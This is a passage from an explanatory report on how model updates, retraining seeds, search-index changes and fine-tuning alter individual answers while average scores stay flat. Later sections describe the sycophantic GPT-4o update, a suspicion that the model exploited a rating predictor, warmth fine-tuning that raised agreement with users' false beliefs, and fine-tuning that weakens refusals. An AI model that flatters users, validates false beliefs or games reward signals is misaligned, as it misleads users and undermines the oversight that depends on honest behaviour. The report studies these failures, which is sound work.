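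Some changes reversed at the next update. On Omni-MATH hard, results changed reliably on 23 of the 100 problems between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and on 24 between GPT-5.5 and Sol. But they differed reliably on only 15 between GPT-5.4 and Sol, so a customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have seen fewer changes.

One answer per item would have missed many of the changes. Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model. Across all nine comparisons, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, these single answers showed no flip for 232 of the 457 reliable changes and a flip in the wrong direction for another 18. On IFBench, single answers from GPT-5.4 and Sol showed 32 gains and 31 losses, which suggests an almost unchanged score, although the average over 50 runs had fallen by two points.

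Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests with room for change, so the shares of changed items do not apply to every kind of work. They tried 30 items from each of 11 tests and looked for those that at least one model got right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. Only two items from MMLU-Pro, a widely used test, met this condition, compared with 13 from SuperGPQA and 21 from Omni-MATH hard. Fewer items are likely to change when models get nearly every item always right or always wrong. The study also covered only one company's models.

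### When exact format counts

The IFBench result depends heavily on how strictly the answers are graded. A program checks whether each response satisfies constraints in the prompt, using either strict or loose scoring. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced both methods for an earlier test. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks versions with every combination of the formatting marks, first line and last line removed, and accepts the response if any version passes. An otherwise correct email can therefore pass even if the model added an introductory sentence.

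Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when the same responses were scored loosely. Each model gave 15,000 responses. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the number that failed both checks rose only from 4,528 to 4,534, while the number that failed only the strict check rose from 771 to 1,352. Compared with GPT-5.4, Sol scored two points lower under strict scoring and about 0.7 points higher under loose scoring.

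An extra opening line may make no difference to a person reading the answer, but a program that expects the first character to begin a data record may fail, even if the rest of the response is correct. The program's developer could rewrite it to ignore extra lines, or treat the new format as a fault in the update.

The strict result does not mean that Sol is generally worse at producing output for programs. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, acknowledges that some of the benchmark's constraints may seem unnatural or contrived. The other two tests only required models to put the answer on a final line, and Sol did this slightly more reliably than GPT-5.5. Formatting failures fell from 371 to 288 of 25,000 responses on SuperGPQA, and from 26 to none of 5,000 on Omni-MATH hard.

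Loose scoring can pass a response that should fail, for example when removing the first line brings an answer under its word limit. The nearly level loose score is also an average, so gains and losses on individual items may cancel out there too. Xu and Wu classified individual items only under strict scoring, so their results don't show whether this happened.

Sol also wrote more on IFBench. The median number of prompt and response tokens per request rose by 13 per cent from GPT-5.5, but the 95th percentile rose by 68 per cent. A customer who pays by the token would notice the increase even if accuracy stayed the same.

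*GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, a July 2026 report from the AI evaluation company Toloka, found a similar problem in office tasks. Models had to look up records, apply company policies and leave a database in exactly the right state. Over 711 tasks, each run five times, Sol scored 3.7 or 4.0 points below GPT-5.5, depending on the reasoning setting, although it scored higher on seven of eight public tests of AI agents. In most of the tasks that GPT-5.5 reliably passed and a GPT-5.6 model reliably failed, the newer model took unnecessary actions, such as creating a duplicate record, or wrote a wrong value. Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and Sol in July, so it could not rule out changes to the service either.

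Updates can also affect prompts that people have tuned for an older version. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant passages were to search queries. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human grades on the same passages fell from 56 to 36 per cent under one prompting method but rose from 39 to 45 per cent under another. An update from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 raised average agreement under the first method, but the rate of newly wrong grades was still 5.7 per cent. Some of these may be noise, because Yu and colleagues repeated tests only on the related Gemini Flash models and checked only whether the averages stayed stable.

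### Llama and Qwen with ten answers per question

Cacioli had already used repeated sampling to compare smaller open models. Instead of Fisher's test, Cacioli used the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the measurement error:

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of ten answers that the old and new versions got right. SEM is each version's standard error of measurement, SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the spread of p across questions and r measures how closely results from the two halves of the runs match. A question counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

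By this measure, results changed on 21 per cent of the 2,000 questions between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and on 28 per cent between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, although the averages rose by only 1.6 and 2.8 points. Llama declined in physics and gained in law, while Qwen did the opposite. Changes on individual questions were only weakly correlated between the families (r = 0.11), so the questions themselves explain little of the pattern.

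The index probably counts too many changes, because it uses one estimate of noise for every question. Most questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, so they had almost no noise and made the estimate too low for the others. For Llama, the smallest difference that counted was 0.167, so a difference of two correct answers out of ten was enough. But if both versions have a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, their results will differ by at least two about half the time. Cacioli acknowledges this limitation, but reports that separate estimates by difficulty found even more change. Fisher's test avoids the problem by using each question's own results.

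Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and concluded that Qwen's losses did not exceed chance, because there were 254 losses and the 95th percentile of the shuffles was 299. Tossing a coin to decide the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changes would give the same 95th percentile. This suggests that the shuffle moved all ten answers to a question together, so it tested whether losses were unusually common among the changes rather than whether the changes were real. Qwen had more gains than losses, so its losses could not have passed this test. The size of the changes is better evidence that many of the losses were real, since the median change among Qwen's reliably changed questions, in either direction, was 90 percentage points.

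The evidence for Llama is less clear. Cacioli compares 321 gains and 270 losses with a chance threshold of 229. But the percentages reported for the full test correspond to 220 gains and 206 losses, both below that threshold.

These problems also affect Cacioli's finding that single answers missed 42 per cent of reliable changes, but Xu and Wu's stricter method gave a similar result, 51 per cent.

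Cacioli suggests that three answers per question are enough for good reliability. That may be enough to tell easy questions from hard ones, but not to establish a change on a particular question, because even a switch from three right answers to three wrong ones gives a p-value of 0.1 in Fisher's test. The study also covered only two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all compressed to about five bits.

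### Predicting which answers will get worse

If developers could predict which requests an update would harm, they could send those requests to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether such predictions are possible for five updates to open models, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming tests. Llama 3.1 scored 0.6 points below Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro, but it got wrong 29 per cent of the questions that Llama 3 had got right. Each model answered each question once, at temperature 0.

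On multiple-choice tests, the best simple predictor of a newly wrong answer was the new model's low confidence in it. Sheng and Lu measured each predictor by the chance that a newly wrong answer would receive a higher risk score than one that stayed right, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 if the developer knew which questions the old model had got right. Without that knowledge, it scored only 0.59 to 0.63, probably because the new model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong.

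Comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text was often a useful predictor for harder mathematics and programming. A program can look plausible at every step and still fail, so confidence alone may be a weaker sign that it works. But no predictor was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely helped.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. In their best example, this fixed five of 17 newly wrong programming answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems out of 164. In the other two examples, comparing the versions did not raise accuracy, because sending requests back also lost some of the new model's improvements. They chose the predictors after seeing the results, so the method might do worse on a new update. It also works only while the old model is available.

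### Changing only the search index

Answers can also change when the language model stays the same. Many systems search a collection of documents and give the results to the model along with the user's question. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) expanded the search index of one such system from one section of a web collection to seven. They kept the model, prompt and search method fixed, and asked each of 400 questions twice with each index.

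Some answers differ even when the index does not, so Ning and Li subtracted this background level:

excess churn = disagreement between indexes − disagreement within the same index

A second language model judged whether two answers meant the same thing. Answers disagreed 21.1 per cent of the time between indexes and 10.9 per cent within the same index, an excess of 10.25 points, while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Comparing exact wording without subtracting the same-index rate would have been misleading, because 75 per cent of pairs differed in wording even with the same index.

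For 40 questions, the system's two answers agreed both before and after the expansion, but the answer itself changed. Asked about Darth Vader's ship in *Star Wars*, the system answered "Devastator" both times with the small index and "Executor" both times with the large one. Another answer improved from "unknown" to the correct actor. In 35 of the 40 cases, none of the four answers matched the reference answer, so the changes did not affect accuracy. *MUSCLE* argues that even a change from one wrong answer to another can matter, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

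Churn varied with the test. On 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA, excess churn was only 2.1 points and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. Most answers stayed the same after the expansion, even though, on average, only about one of the eight documents supplied for each question remained. Ning and Li tested only one way of expanding one index, and on both tests the model was more accurate without any search results. A better-tuned system might therefore behave differently.

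## Retraining with a new random seed: robustness and subgroup errors

The two equally accurate networks in *Positive-Congruent Training* differed only in their random starting points, yet they gave different answers on a tenth of the test images. A developer who retrains a model with the same recipe can therefore change many of its answers unintentionally.

### What the seed controls

Training software makes many random choices using a sequence of numbers determined by a starting value, the seed. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) list the main choices: how to split the data into training and test sets, the initial value of each parameter, and the order of the training examples. Some methods add others, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

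These choices affect the result because training adjusts the parameters in small steps, each calculated from a small batch of examples. Many sets of parameters fit the data about equally well, so small early differences can decide which set training reaches. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, cites a study by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting parameters produced as much churn as changing the whole seed. Jordan reproduced the effect but found that it depended on the length of training.

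Fixing the seed does not always make training repeatable, because rounding can still vary from run to run, as it does when a server runs a finished model. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained networks 16 times with the same seed, data, software and hardware, and got different models.

### The same test score from different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same data. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Each run started with the same BERT parameters and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting parameters of a small classifier on top of BERT.

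On MNLI, a standard test that resembles the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of items, so churn was about 7 per cent.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test that includes sentences on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. That often works, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19. The MNLI score did not reveal this, presumably because the shortcut fails on few of its items.

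The models' results were fairly consistent in five of the six main HANS categories. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent on the swapped sentences, so even the best model had learned the grammatical rule only in part. But the models seem to have found distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that relied on the shortcut lie in separate regions of low loss from those that did not.

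*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This is a problem when the models behave differently on other inputs that matter in practice.

Underspecification differs from cases in which the training data rewards a shortcut. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every retrained copy of such a model is likely to have the same fault. In an underspecified model, the fault can appear or disappear when the seed changes, so checking the old version for it provides no evidence about the new one.

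D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection. They tested the models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in more varied settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (%) | ResNet-50: standard deviation (points) | BiT: mean accuracy (%) | BiT: standard deviation (points) |
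|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

Copies of ResNet-50 varied about 24 times as much in accuracy on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. These tests used the most severe distortions, so milder ones would probably produce less variation. A copy's ImageNet score was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted images. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of ObjectNet photographs, although average accuracy hardly varied between copies on either set.

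### Subgroups and fairness measures

The overall score can also represent a subgroup poorly. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than overall. But results for smaller groups are noisier, so they shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much accuracy varied for random groups of the same size. Only one of the four skin types they tested, which had 798 images, varied significantly more than the random groups (p = 0.03). Four tests would give at least one p-value this low about 11 per cent of the time by chance alone, so the evidence is weak, and they call it exploratory.

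Their evidence on eye disease is stronger. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic damage in retinal photographs differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave predicted probabilities that were about equally reliable for the familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability for the new one.

Seeds can also change how much a model relies on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent, but the correlation between a model's tendency to link a profession with "she" or "he" and the real share of women in that profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

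Ganesh and colleagues examined why fairness measures vary so much between training runs. They trained small networks 50 times to predict from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000, and compared the results for men and women using a measure called average odds:

average odds gap = (|difference in true positive rates| + |difference in false positive rates|) / 2

The true positive rate is the share of high earners the model correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of other people it wrongly labels as high earners. The gap varied widely between runs, while the overall score stayed within a much narrower range.

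Most of the variation came from the order of the training data. When Ganesh and colleagues fixed the order and changed only the initial parameters, the gap rose and fell almost identically across runs (average correlation 0.94). When they fixed the initial parameters and changed the order, the correlation was 0.04. High-earning women, the smallest group in the data, were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their predictions change at least once late in training. The most recent batches had the most influence. A developer could reorder the examples in one final pass through the data to shift accuracy between groups, reducing or creating a bias, with little effect on overall accuracy.

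*An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found a similar pattern in face photographs. Changing the seed affected accuracy for Asian people, a minority in the data, more than changing any of the training settings the paper examined.

Such variation can decide whether a model passes an audit. Qian and colleagues used a measure of disparate impact on which 0 per cent means no gender gap, and a limit of 20 per cent that had featured in a US legal case. Two runs with the same seed produced models at 17.9 per cent, which passes, and 20.4 per cent, which fails. They tested 27 training methods on seven measures, and the widest range they found was in the gender gap in positive predictions, which varied from 27.3 to 39.9 per cent over 16 runs. For one standard network, the same gap varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

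### When a person's result depends on the seed

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models that perform almost equally well give conflicting predictions. They start with a baseline model h₀ and consider every competing model h whose error rate is at most ε higher. They then define two measures over n people, where xᵢ is the data about person i:

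ambiguity = (1/n) Σ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term in square brackets equals one if the two predictions differ and zero otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if one competing model replaced the current one. In one of their examples, four models are each wrong about a different quarter of 100 people. All four are 75 per cent accurate and any two disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50 per cent. Ambiguity is 100 per cent, because everyone's prediction depends on the choice of model.

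Marx and colleagues applied the measures to data on 5,380 US defendants, using models that predict whether a person will be arrested again. The best model was wrong about 32.7 per cent of them. Among models at most one percentage point worse, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy 17 per cent. For models predicting arrests for violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9 per cent for African Americans and 37.2 per cent for white people.

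These figures are worst cases because Marx and colleagues searched all simple linear models for the ones that disagreed most, rather than retraining one model with new seeds. When they instead fitted 1,100 models by a standard method, ambiguity fell to 10 per cent and discrepancy to 7 per cent.

Even so, the problem is serious for the people affected. Suppose a bank retrains its loan model with ten different random seeds, all ten versions are equally accurate, and five would refuse a particular applicant. If the bank happens to use one of those five, the applicant loses the loan because of an arbitrary seed. The bank cannot defend the refusal by citing the model's accuracy, because five equally accurate versions would have approved the loan. Marx and colleagues suggest that people in this position should be able to contest the result, and that developers consider giving them the favourable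 prediction or not using the model at all.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that when equally accurate models disagree about a person, their predictions for that person are unreliable, and it proposes measuring this disagreement under the EU's AI law. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, in several medical tasks, models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave conflicting predictions for the same patient. Combining several models and withholding predictions in uncertain cases made the results more accurate and stable, but someone must then decide those cases.

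### Equal loss and different results after further training

Loss has a similar weakness. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained language models on text from an artificial grammar, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. Two models of the same design reached 3.204 and 3.206. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to recognise a feature of the grammar. The classifier was 89.9 per cent accurate for the first model and 83.1 per cent for the second.

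They had trained the second model to do badly on such tasks without raising its loss, so this experiment shows only what is possible. Ordinary choices had smaller effects. When training continued after the loss levelled off, accuracy on two artificial datasets rose by 1.6 and 4.0 points. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. None of these experiments tested the effect of changing only the seed.

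Liu and colleagues attributed the differences to how sharply the loss rises around the final parameters. They proved, under certain assumptions, that the noise in ordinary training moves a model towards flatter regions, where small changes in the parameters barely affect the loss. In their experiments, models in flatter regions did better on the later tasks.

When the two models are close to the lowest possible loss, they assign almost the same probabilities to this text, so even comparing their output distributions on it would reveal little. The difference appears only after further training. A company that releases an updated model for customers to fine-tune should therefore also compare fine-tuned copies of the old and new versions. Models trained on real text do not get as close to the lowest possible loss, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain.

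### Seeds and language models since 2025

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each size, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the largest models, whose loss had briefly jumped during training.

Individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of identical answers and pₑ is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If the models choose each of four options equally often, this means that two models agree on only about 62 per cent of questions. Scores for gender bias also varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that small or poorly made tests caused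 much of the variation.

Larger models may agree more across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between models trained with different seeds. During training, the models became more alike, then less alike, then slowly more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and those that carry most of the meaning. An average over all tokens can therefore hide disagreement on the words that matter most.

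Studies that train larger models with several seeds mostly report average scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 per cent for three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. Because nearly half the answers were wrong in each run, the three models could still differ on many individual questions despite their close averages.

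Fine-tuning adds its own variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that the seed used in fine-tuning significantly affected both overall scores and the consistency of individual predictions. The seed can also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data and measured how harmful their responses were. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, although some of that difference came from random sampling of the answers.

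### Reducing churn in routine retraining

Developers usually retrain because they have new data, which adds to the effect of the seed. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier whose accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent. If the new version only corrects old mistakes, churn is 1 per cent. If it corrects all the old mistakes but makes new ones on 9 per cent of inputs, churn is 19 per cent. Churn also makes the improvement harder to prove. A developer would need to check about ten changed predictions in the first case, but almost 1,000 in the second.

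Their remedy trains the new model on targets that take the old model's output into account. For a true label y of +1 or −1 and an old output f(x), the target is:

α·f(x) + (1 − α)·y if the old model was right

ε·y if the old model was wrong

The developer sets α and ε between 0 and 1. Here ε is a weight, not the error tolerance used by Marx and colleagues. A larger α keeps the new model closer to the old one, and a smaller ε puts less pressure on it to correct old mistakes.

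With α and ε both set to 0.5, churn fell by between 14 and 46 per cent across three datasets and three learning algorithms. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the level reached without the method. A low ε reduced churn further but also reduced the gain in accuracy. In one test, accuracy fell sharply when α exceeded 0.8. A more elaborate version prepares the first model by training 30 models in succession on altered copies of the data. It required much more computation but reduced churn only slightly more on average.

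*Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training a new model to imitate the old one's outputs is equivalent to setting an explicit limit on churn. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reports that training copies of a network together, so that they learned from each other's predictions, reduced the difference between retrained versions by 35 per cent. This was about as much as averaging two models, and the final model needed no more compute to run.

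Removing the randomness is not a good alternative, because *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) notes that many causes of churn are also crucial to good performance. Developers can at least estimate the churn in advance by measuring how much the predictions of near-optimal models differ, as Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues do in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024).

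### Seed variation as the baseline for an update

If retraining with a new seed changes 7 per cent of answers, it may seem unfair to object to an update that changes no more than that. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* treats the difference between two retrained copies as the minimum developers should expect between versions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also argues that researchers should judge every measured effect against repeated runs with different seeds. In its experiments, variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

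Jordan's results support this view. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, but the differences were mostly luck. Runs in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Errors on different images were also close to independent. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, independent errors on n images would give the accuracy a variance of (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the actual 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance in the networks' true accuracy was about one-twentieth of the variance in their test scores.

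Seed variation is therefore the right baseline for deciding whether new data or a new training method caused a change. But versions that differ only by seed are not interchangeable for someone who relies on particular answers, because a changed answer affects them in the same way whether the seed or the new data caused it. Only 36 per cent of the networks classified one of Jordan's test images correctly, so two networks of the same overall quality could easily disagree about it.

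Jordan also found exceptions, in which networks differed in true accuracy. This happened when the test images came from a different source than the training images, and with fine-tuned copies of the larger version of BERT. In such cases, accepting any change within the range of seed variation would excuse serious losses. A new version of McCoy and colleagues' model could fall from 50 to 5 per cent on the swapped sentences and still be within the range of their 100 runs. The acceptable margin should depend on how much change users can tolerate, even if ordinary retraining often exceeds it.

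The baseline also suits only updates that involve retraining. A compressed model or one running on new serving code starts from the old model's parameters, so developers should compare any change with repeated runs of the old model. Comparing it with the variation between seeds instead could make a damaging change look normal.

Even for retraining, the baseline can be too expensive to measure. *ReScraper* (2026) measured seed variation only for its smallest model, with 400 million parameters, because of the cost of training. For fairness measures, Ganesh and colleagues propose replacing repeated training runs with a single run, testing the model after each of the later passes through the data. The results had nearly the same distribution as those from 200 separate runs, but the networks tested had only one hidden layer of 64 units.

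## Conduct the metrics left out: GPT-4o in April 2025 and fine-tuned models

Accuracy tests reveal little about whether a chatbot flatters its users or helps them with dangerous requests. Developers change this behaviour deliberately when they train a model's personality, and can change it accidentally when they train the model for another task.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

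OpenAI had produced the update in its usual way. Its staff test many small changes to training separately, then combine them in one model. They fine-tune that model on examples of ideal responses, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes those that score well on several reward signals more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

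The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the company ran four kinds of check.

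| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it | Some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
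| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process.

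OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### A missing test and a misleading one

Two things went wrong with the metrics. One was the missing sycophancy test.

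The other problem was that the A/B test partly measured what training had rewarded. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. If training on that feedback makes a model more agreeable, an A/B test based on users' ratings will tend to show an improvement. That result is evidence that training worked, but not that users are better off. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

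These problems need different remedies. A sycophancy test would fill the gap, but it would not make user approval a reliable measure of other traits that people like in the short term. A larger A/B test would not help much either, because it would only estimate approval more precisely, and approval was the wrong quantity to measure.

Lambert argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it expanded its tests. Lambert suspects the company trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and the main model learned to exploit it. OpenAI has not described the system in that much detail. Lambert also cites the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do.

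Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a far better assistant in most conversations and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test's average could have been accurate and still hidden the harm, just as a total score can hide a loss in one subgroup. Memory makes such cases harder to find. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI would have had to simulate many users with different histories to test for this in advance.

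Testing each change separately was another weakness, because several changes may each weaken a safeguard too little to notice but have a large effect together. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but not for the trait that the combination had affected.

### How much weight to give the testers

The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem but did not identify it. Sycophancy was not explicitly part of their work, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Lambert notes that engineers naturally trust measurements over a feeling, and estimates that the company had hundreds of measured signals to consider.

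How much weight the testers' doubts deserved at the time depends on how often testers had similar doubts about updates that proved harmless, which OpenAI has not reported. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to 80 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. Of 100 updates, they will object to eight faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a serious fault from 10 to 31 per cent. That is a good reason to delay the update and find out what the testers noticed, but not enough to abandon it.

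Good scores on other traits, even a hundred of them, barely weaken that reason if none of the tests covers the trait that worries the testers. Similarly, Dutta and colleagues discovered compressed models' failures to follow instructions by reading the answers.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

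These commitments widen the evidence that OpenAI considers, but the company did not state how much sycophancy would be enough to stop a launch.

### Training a model to be warmer

A controlled experiment shows that changing a model's personality can cause similar harm while barely changing its standard scores. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models on 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, after rewriting the model's reply in each pair to sound warmer while keeping the same content.

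They then compared the warm models with the originals on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates between 4 and 35 per cent, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 4.9 on general knowledge, and 7.4 on average across the four tests. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

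To test for sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues added a false belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' on these questions. Even when the user had not stated a false belief, expressing sadness widened the gap in error rates from about 7 points to 12.

Standard tests showed little of this. Four of the five warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K. The smallest, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, lost 8.6 points on MMLU but not on GSM8K. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals on AdvBench, a common safety test. A developer who checked only knowledge, mathematics and refusals would have approved most of the warm models.

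Still, the warm models did worse on general knowledge when they had to answer in their own words, so the stable scores do not show that all their abilities were intact. Multiple-choice tests may be less sensitive to a change of style because the model only has to select an option.

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether any fine-tuning would have raised errors. They trained two of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold models' errors rose by at most 3 points in any condition and fell by as much as 13 in some, so the warm style was probably responsible for the warm models' added errors. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but after accounting for length, their errors still rose by an average of 7 points.

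Errors also rose without retraining, though less consistently, when the original versions of two models were given system-prompt instructions to be warm. The largest increases, 14 points for one model and 12 for the other, came on questions containing false beliefs. An operator who changes only the chatbot's tone therefore also needs to check its accuracy, including on questions from users who are upset or mistaken.

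### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The training for warmth left refusals intact, but other fine-tuning sometimes weakens them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists five studies, beginning with one by Qi and colleagues in 2023, in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction-following examples weakened a model's safety training.

Even fine-tuning on school mathematics can make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes fine-tuning small Gemma and Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the originals fixed. Both models became substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples reduced their safety more.

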